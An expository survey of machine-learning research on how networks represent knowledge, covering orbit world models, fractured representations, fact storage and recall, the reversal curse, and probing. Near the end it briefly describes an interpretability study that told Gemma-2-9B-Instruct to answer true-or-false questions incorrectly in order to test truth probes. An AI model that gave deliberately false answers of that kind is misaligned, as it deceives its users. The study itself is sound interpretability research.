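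A low score also doesn't show what the network does use. The tester has to propose a world model before testing for it, which Vafa and colleagues name as a limitation.

They also tried a small version of the force task on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompts included ten force values for each solar system but didn't label them as forces, so the models had to work out what the numbers represented as well as predict them. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

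### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the orbit failure by changing the set-up in three steps. They used simpler simulations, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass.

Liu and colleagues first examined the input encoding of the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. A transformer starts with a random vector for each token, so the vectors for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant bins, and training has to establish which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction along which the token vectors lined up in order of position, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. The network had a rough map of space, but the points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds on it. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate without an accurate map.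 The network might have stored a better map in a more complicated form, but Liu and colleagues showed that other settings could produce a good linear one.

To see which settings mattered, they trained small transformers on simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

For 100,000 tokens, this gives an error of about 0.0006 with 128 bins and 0.009 with 1,024, because each bin has fewer examples when there are more bins. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped much less as the dataset approached 100 million tokens, and longer token vectors made little difference. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. But coarser bins make predictions less precise, so the best number of bins balances the quality of the map against precision.

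The second step was to feed in the coordinates as plain numbers, which removes the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues identified a likely reason. A network that predicts a long path uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors accumulate. Bins limit these errors because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values, but plain numbers can drift without limit, and some simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network better at handling inaccurate inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size. Without noise, bins could still give better predictions when there was plenty of data, as in the original experiment.

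Better predictions did not bring Newton's law with them, so the third step was to restrict how much of the past the network received. For a short interval Δt, Newton's physics gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. Two past positions are therefore enough, provided that the network works out the force. Liu and colleagues compared networks that received 2 and 100 past positions, and tested how well a weighted sum of their internal activity could recover the force or the shape of the ellipse.

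| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Accuracy of predicted paths | Lower | Higher |

The network with the long history had learned a method like Kepler's, and the one with the short history had learned a method like Newton's. In principle, either could have used the other's method. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, which determine the whole ellipse when the sun's mass is known, and a network with 100 positions can ignore all but the last two. The length of the history acted as an inductive bias, changing which method training favoured.

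### Data, training or encoding?

The data was correct and plentiful, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation of the orbit failure. More data would have improved the map of space, but only slowly.

The encoding was part of the cause because it made training harder, even though it kept the information the network needed. A bin number gives a planet's coordinate to within a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the sun. Similarly, a language model's tokens contain the spelling of words, but in a form that makes it harder to learn.

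The training objective also contributed, because it rewarded only accurate positions. When the longer history was available, fitting ellipses predicted positions better than calculating forces did, so the objective did not favor Newton's solution. A network that fits ellipses has a good representation for predicting orbits but a poor one for predicting forces, so the same weights can have a representation error on one task and not on another.

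This diagnosis is incomplete. The inductive bias probe measures what a network uses when fine-tuned, and the network may not use a force even if a weighted sum can recover that force from its activity. The fixed sun also made the problem easier, since Vafa and colleagues' network had to handle suns of different masses.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it can do. The activity of a hidden unit across all the pixels also forms a picture, so people can see what each unit contributes.

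Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. The site set no target, and one line of breeding happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two pictures look identical.

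The hidden units differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. A unit that computes e^(−x²) can produce this symmetry because its value is the same at x and −x, and later units that build on it keep the symmetry. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final picture, after 12 layers.

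Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do the same job, such as drawing each half of a symmetrical face, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such structures, possibly in large models too. They call the ideal alternative a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

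Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions. They chose which examples to print but published the complete set. They argue that the difference matters for later learning, which also works by changing weights. If almost every small change breaks the symmetry of the face, the network is a poor starting point for learning to draw another face.

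### Is the comparison fair?

Disorder in single units can leave a network's predictions unharmed. Suppose one network stores a face's width w and height h in two units, and another stores w + h and w − h. Later layers can undo the mixing, so the outputs are the same, but changing one unit of the second network alters both the width and the height. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues more generally that training on observed data alone cannot distinguish between internal structures that fit the data equally well, even if changing one part affects them differently.

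To test whether this kind of mixing explained their result, Kumar and colleagues recombined the units using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which activity varies. They also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways. The disorder also appeared in networks built from ReLU units, a standard type in modern networks.

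Picbreeder's method of breeding is a more serious complication. It made new pictures by altering networks, and visitors kept the pictures they liked, so it favoured networks that produce good pictures when their weights change. Varying the weights tests for this same property. The trained network only had to reproduce one fixed picture, so its training never rewarded useful variations.

Kumar and colleagues think the evolved network's history is part of the explanation. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before any image resembled a skull, and later generations built on it. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same type of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but set existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which suggests that a fixed target may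 matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

It is less clear how far results from a network that draws one picture apply to language models. The skull network learns from a single example of a face, while a language model learns from a huge number of related examples, and one general rule may be the easiest way to fit them all. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, but think it might also fragment it further while improving scores.

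Their evidence from large models consists mostly of inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's hand. These contrasts suggest that the models used different procedures for the same operation, although the ape's hand may also have been harder because such pictures are rarer. GPT-4's success does not show that it used a single procedure, since a fractured network can give right answers wherever it has enough training data.

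### Later tests

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) turns the experiment with single weights into a score. The researchers changed each non-zero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this check. A weight with almost no effect also passes, so the score measures how robust the picture is more than whether each weight has a clear meaning.

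They applied it to trained networks after pruning, which removes weights or units. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on the skull and on two other Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple. Networks pruned by removing units that closely resembled others in the same layer scored above zero on all three images, with the same number of weights left. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers. When Do and colleagues kept an evolved network's wiring and retrained its other weights by gradient descent, some of the units became symmetrical. Gradient descent can therefore produce a partly unified structure if the architecture favours one. But the structure disappeared when a single network had to draw three different pictures. This suggests that variety alone may not unify a representation, although three unrelated pictures are a weak test of what training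 on thousands of skulls might do.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. In a skull network bred this way, changing a single weight altered the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left a recognisable skull. No weight controlled a feature, such as the opening of the mouth, as neatly as weights did in the human-bred network.

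Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get better structure from gradient descent directly. Two of the four researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also proposed the original hypothesis. Their method adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ L_aux.

L_task measures errors on the task. L_aux comes from an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress the first network's internal activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so reducing L_aux pushes the first network towards them, and λ sets how strongly. In successful runs on the butterfly, more of the hidden units were symmetrical, but the network drew the insect's body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random starting weights.

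Sheppard and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether regular activity also helps with unseen cases. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97 and measured how many steps it took to get at least 99 per cent of the other half right. With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps, and adding the most effective version of the autoencoder cut it to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same version cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs with it failed to generalise in the time allowed.

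This is better evidence than pictures of hidden units that internal structure matters, because the problems were new to the transformer. The evidence is weaker that the autoencoder works by learning what regular activity looks like. In one version, an autoencoder with fixed random weights still reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, while one that learned reduced it to 13,000. Part of the benefit may come from forcing the activity into fewer dimensions.

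Nobody has shown that the method works on a large language model, and the evidence about fracture in these models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite research showing that language models represent days of the week and colours in simple geometric arrangements, which suggests good structure. They also cite a study in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3 per cent after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured representations of other subjects, but testing this would require better measures of fracture than researchers now have.

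## Facts a language model has seen and cannot give back

The orbit network failed when researchers gave it a new task. Language models also fail at the task they trained for, giving wrong answers about facts that were in their training text. A wrong answer to a factual question can have three sources:

- The model never saw the fact.
- The model saw the fact but had too little memory to store it exactly.
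- The model stored the fact but does not produce it in reply to this question.

If a model lacks a fact because it never saw it, that is an acquisition error. If it has too little memory, that is a representation error, because no setting of the weights could hold all the facts exactly. If it can produce a stored fact in one context but not in another, that is a recall failure. The wrong answers look alike in all three cases, so researchers tell them apart by controlling what a model has seen or by testing the same fact in several ways.

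### Too many facts for the memory

The singleton-rate theorem limits how well a model can do on facts missing from its training data. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, add a limit for facts the model has seen. They consider N questions with K possible answers each, and choose the right answers at random so that no pattern helps. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions and stores what it has learned in B bits of memory. It must then answer a question picked at random from all N without looking anything up.

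Suppose there are 200 questions with 10 possible answers each, and a learner has seen the answers to 96 of them but can store only 160 bits. Storing one answer exactly takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so storing all 96 would take about 319 bits. The learner has only 160/96 ≈ 1.67 bits per answer, so it must get some of them wrong.

A counting argument gives a rough idea of how many. There are 10⁹⁶, or about 2³¹⁹, possible lists of 96 answers, but the memory has only 2¹⁶⁰ states. Each state therefore has to stand for about 2¹⁵⁹ different lists, and the learner reads the same list back for all of them. It makes the fewest mistakes if those lists are as similar as possible. The number of lists that differ from a given one in a share D of places is roughly

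2^(96 × [h(D) + D log₂ 9]), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

The term h(D) accounts for the ways to choose which answers are wrong, and log₂ 9 comes from the nine possible wrong values for each. The exponent reaches 159 when D is about 0.26, or about 25 mistakes in 96 answers.

In general, let δ(r) be the smallest D for which log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) is at most r. Wang and colleagues prove that

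error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

The first term covers facts the learner has seen, and the second covers the rest, where it can only guess. In the example, the error is at least

0.48 × 0.26 + 0.52 × 0.90 ≈ 0.125 + 0.468 ≈ 0.59.

The learner therefore gets at least 26 per cent of the seen facts wrong and about 59 per cent of all questions. With unlimited memory it would still get 47 per cent of all questions wrong, because it never saw 104 of the 200 facts.

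The bound holds for every way of encoding the facts, and good codes come close to it when there are many facts. A simpler learner could store 48 answers exactly and guess the other 48, getting 45 per cent of the seen facts and 68 per cent of all questions wrong. Storing every answer coarsely is better in theory, but it requires a code that compresses all the facts together, and training may not find one.

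The bound favors the learner in one way, because it counts only the memory used for answers. Recording which 96 of the 200 questions it has seen would take about another 196 bits, more than its entire memory. But the bound also assumes random answers, which puts the learner at a disadvantage because real facts depend on one another. If one stored fact answers ten questions, the same memory covers ten times as many questions.

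### Adding invented facts to real models

To look for this effect in language models, Wang and colleagues invented names and gave each a random digit from 0 to 9. They taught these facts to existing models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank controls the number of extra weights. The table gives the share of wrong answers when they asked Qwen3-8B directly about facts it had trained on. Random guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

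| Rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Errors rise with the number of facts and fall with the rank, as the bound predicts. Structure also reduced the error, from 44.7 per cent on 8,192 questions about independent facts to 9.1 per cent when about 820 underlying facts determined the answers to the same number of questions.

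A shortage of memory cannot explain all these errors. If the model either has a fact or guesses, then at rank 16 an error of 38.2 per cent means that it retained about 4,700 of the 8,192 facts, while 86.2 per cent means that it retained only about 1,200 of the 28,672. The same number of extra weights held fewer facts after training on more of them. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner free to choose what to store never does worse with more facts, because it can ignore the surplus. Two possible causes, both acquisition errors, are that the facts interfered with one another during training or that training stopped before the model could fit them.

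Rewording the questions revealed another kind of error. A version of Qwen-32B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning learned 512 facts and got 3.5 per cent wrong when asked directly, 15.2 per cent wrong when the question was paraphrased, and 19.4 per cent wrong when the wording of the relation changed. The model had evidently stored most of these facts, so the additional mistakes are recall failures. The bound does not cover them, since it treats a stored answer as equally available under any wording.

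Wang and colleagues use the rank only as a rough proxy for memory, so it cannot be used in the formula as a number of bits. The experiments support the direction of the predictions, but not the exact numbers. They also use arbitrary digits attached to invented names, and storing these does not help a model with anything else.

### Facts that are encoded but not known

Nobody can list every fact in a commercial model's training data, let alone measure the model's memory in bits. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore tested each fact in different contexts. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers per question from 13 models, with and without thinking (written reasoning steps).

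One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the beginning of the Wikipedia article, up to the words just before Paterson's name. The model then either completes the sentence or answers a question about who the bassist was. They count a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right on at least one of these two tasks. The model must answer without thinking first, so that it cannot work out the answer.

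To test whether the model knows the fact, they remove the article and ask four questions. Two ask for the band's bassist, in different words, and two ask for the band that Paterson helped to form. A fact counts as known only if more than half of the model's answers to each of the four questions are right. The remaining four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Calderon and colleagues use the results to sort facts into knowledge profiles. The table leaves out a fifth profile, for facts that a model has not encoded but knows with thinking. This profile makes up less than 1 per cent of facts for each of these models.

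| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The strongest models in the study, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of such facts, but at most about 20 per cent of facts that the model had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has encoded.

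Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently with thinking, and were not just more likely to give it at least once. They therefore rule out more varied answers, one of which is right by luck, as the main reason thinking helps. The Gemma3 models, which they only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. The models may also have inferred some answers from related facts. This is harder to rule out, although none of the questions requires several steps.

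### What "encoded" measures

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the scoring. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but all four to know it. If a model passed each test independently with a probability of 0.9, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts and know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent, even if the article's text gave it no help. These figures are close to those of the strongest models. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the scoring probably accounts for less of the gap than this. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they required a larger share of right answers, but the difference between passing any test and passing all of them remained.

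The scoring may also exaggerate the finding about rare facts, because requiring success on four questions turns a small difference in reliability into a large difference in scores. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63.3 and 84.6 per cent of these encoded facts, respectively, without thinking.

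The article's opening, typically about 100 words long, may also make the answer easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a language model to select answers that were specific and hard to guess. Even so, a correct completion is weaker evidence that the model has stored a fact than a correct answer to a question asked without the opening.

When a model fails both encoding tests for a fact, the cause is ambiguous too. The fact may have been missing from the training data, or the model may have had too little capacity for it. In the Gemma3 family, the share of what Calderon and colleagues call encoding failures falls from 85 per cent with 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent with 27 billion. This suggests that capacity is the cause, but only if the models saw much the same text. Wang and colleagues could separate the two causes because they chose which facts their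 models saw.

### Other signs of a stored answer

Researchers can also look for the right answer inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers:

K = the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher.

The paper calls knowledge hidden if a score from the model's internal activity gives a higher K than any score from its output probabilities. The internal score comes from a probe trained on answers to other questions.

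One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with a similar name, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The six candidate answers, two right and four wrong, form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

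Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best output-based score's. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B to 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the activity contains information about the answer. It doesn't show that the model could use it to produce the answer, since the probe only scored answers supplied to it.

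Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a smaller hint by starting the reply with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The hint also narrows the possibilities, so a model given "P" as the first letter of the host of the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris without having stored the fact. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and started the answer to each question with its own first token and then with the other's. They chose cases where the model gave the two tokens similar probabilities and the right one was not a likely start. Llama-3.1 8B changed its answer for 74 per cent of questions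 after the right token and 78 per cent after the wrong one, so changing the answer is not a sign of knowledge. But the four models tested completed the right start with less uncertainty than the wrong one in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

That preference is real but modest, and some of the corrected answers may still be guesses. Letting the models reason without a hint provides further support. In 16 attempts, Llama-3.1 8B found the right answer at least once for 77 per cent of the errors that supplying the first token had corrected, against 59 per cent of all its errors. None of these methods is a practical repair, because each needs the right answer, either to supply the hint or to pick out the successful attempt. When the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the right answer, Llama-3.1 8B usually remained more confident in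 its own wrong start.

Some apparent recall failures are caused by the way answers are marked. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models further on medical questions and then tested them on general trivia. In one comparison, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected text fell from 63.1 to 43.8 per cent, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts hardly changed. They examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the retrained one had not. In 77.3 per cent of these, the retrained model's reply had the wrong format or length. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90 per cent of the 300 answers, which shows that the model still had most of these facts and could recall them easily.

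### The reversal curse

A model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may be unable to name Mary Stone's husband. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on statements of the form "A is B" about invented people. When given B, the models were no more likely to produce A, the correct name, than a random name.

"A is B" does not always imply "B is A". Not every animal is a dog, for example, even though every dog is an animal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a valid test of reversal as one in which the relation has a proper inverse, as "wife of" has "husband of". A model that fails such a test has seen all the information it needs, and researchers disagree about what else it lacks.

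| Explanation | What the model lacks after learning "A is B" | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training objective | A link from B to A | Training that requires it to produce A from B |
| Binding | One representation of A that serves both as subject and as answer | A design that provides one, with the same facts |
| Recall | A way to reach a link that it has already stored | Prompts or reasoning that help it to reach A |

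One explanation is that training rewards a model only for predicting a fact in the order the data states it. Training a model to predict the next token in "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" adjusts its weights to make Mary Stone more likely after Tom Smith, but doesn't reward it for producing Tom Smith after Mary Stone. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. When that model is trained only from A to B, the block of weights that would lead from B to A stays at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any other.

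Training on both orders should therefore fix the failure. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that it largely does, and that the models in its controlled tests had learned what an inverse relation means. But the improvement from training on both orders does not rule out the other explanations, because a model could store each order as a separate fact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) ran a more informative test in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on nearly 20,000 artificial facts in both directions and on another 200 in the forward direction only, then tested the reverse of those 200. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. Two other methods hid parts of a statement and trained the model to restore them. With this training, a model that reads text on both sides of a gap scored 100 per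 cent. An ordinary left-to-right model, which received the statement with gaps and then had to write it out in full, scored 99.5 per cent.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then stopped hiding A but still hid B and the relation. Accuracy fell to zero with both methods, and the same happened with two other sets of facts. The model therefore had to be trained to produce A, as well as to read in both directions. For the model that reads both sides of a gap, only hiding both A and B worked reliably, and hiding A alone did not.

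This experiment is also hard to explain as a failure of recall alone. If forward training had already stored a usable link from B to A, and the models lacked only the skill of following links backwards, practice on nearly 20,000 other facts should have taught them that skill, and it should have carried over to the remaining 200. The models got this practice in ordinary training but still scored close to zero, so they lacked something specific to each fact.

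The simplest reading is that hiding A trained the models that succeeded to store the reverse of a fact as a second entry, rather than to store the fact once and use it in both directions. Their internal activity for a fact and its reverse was far apart, and a probe found no consistent step from one to the other, though a more complicated mapping could still connect them.

### One representation for each person

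Next-token prediction can learn to reverse a fact seen only forwards, so the training objective alone does not explain the reversal curse. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers on facts in both directions for one group of entities and in only one direction for another. Each entity was a single symbol with its own learned vector, rather than a name made of tokens. On the missing reverses, the models' mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) was between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 means the right answer always came first.

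When Wang and Sun replaced the symbols with two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent. The facts and the next-token objective were the same, so neither can fully explain the difference. Wang and Sun reported the best test score from any point in training, which makes the successful models look better, but this cannot account for so large a gap.

One of two proposed causes is that a transformer forms separate representations of Tom Smith, one in the lower layers when it reads his name and another in the upper layers when it is about to produce the name. If training never binds the two representations, a fact learned with Tom Smith as the subject does not affect whether the model produces his name as an answer.

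The other is that people with similar names interfere with each other during training. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β be the activity of the hidden units that produce them. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss for each representation, one training step of size η changes a by

Δa = −η ‖α‖² g_a − η (α·β) g_b.

The second term comes from the other person. It disappears only if the two names activate no hidden units in common, so that α·β is zero. Mary Stone and Mary Smith share a first name, so learning about one is likely to disturb what the model has stored about the other.

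To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. The model could then reverse facts without extra data, but deeper versions did less well, as did models trained on data where more people shared a name. With 20 people sharing each name, deeper models could score almost zero. Adding a memory layer that gives each name almost its own set of units improved the results considerably. The same layer did not help a standard transformer that still predicted names, which suggests that a model must bind the two roles before the layer can help.

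The designs work only if the designer knows in advance where an entity's representation forms and that every name refers to exactly one entity. They show that better binding is enough to solve the artificial task, but not that poor binding causes every reversal failure in a commercial model.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models had to practise producing A, but all their models learned from tokens in conventional designs, so the results still fit this account. Without a shared representation of A, a model needs a separate entry for the reverse fact, and only practice at producing A creates one. Ordinary training does not create that entry because of its objective, while binding explains why the model needs it. On this combined account, the reversal curse is a representation error that causes an acquisition error even though the data should have been sufficient.

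### Can recall explain part of it?

The best evidence that the failure is one of recall comes from multiple-choice tests. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that models could answer reversed questions when the right answer was among the options. Calderon and colleagues found the same for facts from Wikipedia. With options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but cannot always recall it.

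But a model can pass such a test without a backward link. If the question asks for Mary Stone's husband and one option is Tom Smith, the model can start from Tom Smith and use the forward link to reach Mary Stone. Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their models succeeded only if they had trained on statements that put the name before the description. Models trained on the opposite order failed the multiple-choice test completely, even when they could answer the same question without options.

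The encoding test of Calderon and colleagues has a similar gap. The correct answer is always the entity that comes second in the article, so a model can pass by storing the fact only in the forward direction. If the model then fails the reverse question, this counts as a recall failure, even though the model may never have stored the fact in reverse. For 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that the larger models did not know, they failed only the reverse questions.

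Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74 per cent when they were reversed. Thinking cut this gap from 9 points to 2. It may have helped the model recall the facts in reverse, or suggest possible answers and check each one in the forward direction. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by training a model on new facts about people in one direction, letting it think about the reversed questions, and recording whether it names the right person before trying any others.

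A gap of 9 points is also far smaller than the near-total failure on invented facts. Popular facts appear in many texts, often in both orders, so a commercial model has probably been trained on many of them in the order that the reverse questions require. Nobody outside the companies knows which orders the training data contained, so the Wikipedia results cannot show how much of the model's success comes from this training.

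## How to find the source of a failure

An engineer can rarely tell from a wrong answer alone whether the data or the representation caused it. The best evidence comes from changing one part of the system, keeping the rest fixed and checking whether the error goes away.

### Changing one thing at a time

The easiest test is to add the failing case to the training data with its correct label and retrain, as in Meek's protocol. If the system still gets the case wrong, the cause may be a wrong label elsewhere in the data, a poor search or a representation that cannot separate this case from others. If the system gets it right, it may have learned something general or only memorised the example. In the odd-or-even spam task, for instance, nearest neighbour will classify any email correctly once that email is in its training data, but still fail on the next one. To tell learning from memorising,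 the engineer can collect several failures of the same kind, train on some and test on the rest.

A broader test is to add many new examples while keeping the encoding and the model family the same. If the error keeps falling, a shortage of data was at least part of the cause. The representation may still be poor, because enough data can make up for an awkward encoding. If the error levels off, more data of the same kind will not help. The encoding may omit a distinction, the model family may be too small, the labels may be systematically wrong, or the new data may miss the same situations as the old. Paren's experiments showed that training time also has to grow with the data.

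The engineer can also change the encoding while keeping the same examples. A sharp drop in error shows that the old encoding made the task harder, but not that it had lost information. The product feature in the exclusive-or example, for instance, added no information that the filter didn't already have. To show that information is missing, the engineer has to find two cases that look identical in the old encoding but need different answers. A new encoding may also change the number of parameters or the speed of training, and either could explain the gain. If the error does not fall, the engineer can conclude only that this new encoding is no better.

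A fourth test is to construct a correct solution within the model family, either by setting the weights by hand or by proving that suitable weights exist. If this works, the family can express the answer, and the fault lies in how the system acquired its content. Training may still be unable to find the solution, as with transformers on the parity task. If the attempt fails, the engineer may have missed a solution, so only a proof of impossibility shows that the family cannot express the answer.

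A hand-built solution also helps separate Meek's optimisation errors from objective errors. If it has a lower training loss than the trained model, a better search might have found it.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

The remaining test is to read the network's internal state with a probe. High accuracy shows that a property of the input can be recovered from the probed layer, but not that the network uses that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing.

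*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that receives three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k and k. The output copies the second unit, and the other two have no effect on it. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit from 5 to 100 would leave the output at 9.

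Trained networks behave similarly. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as verb tense, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

A probe can also learn the task with little help from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes checking for this with a control task, whose labels are arbitrary, so that only the probe can learn them. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control task gives better evidence about the network. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes did worse on the control task than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy on the real task.

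To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change its internal state and observe the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.

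Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 23 features, repeating the test five times. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5 per cent of the model's answers on average, compared with 5.9 per cent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 per cent for random ones. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2 and 8.5 per cent. The probe's features therefore affected the answers more than random ones did, but the probe was poor at identifying which features the answers depended on.

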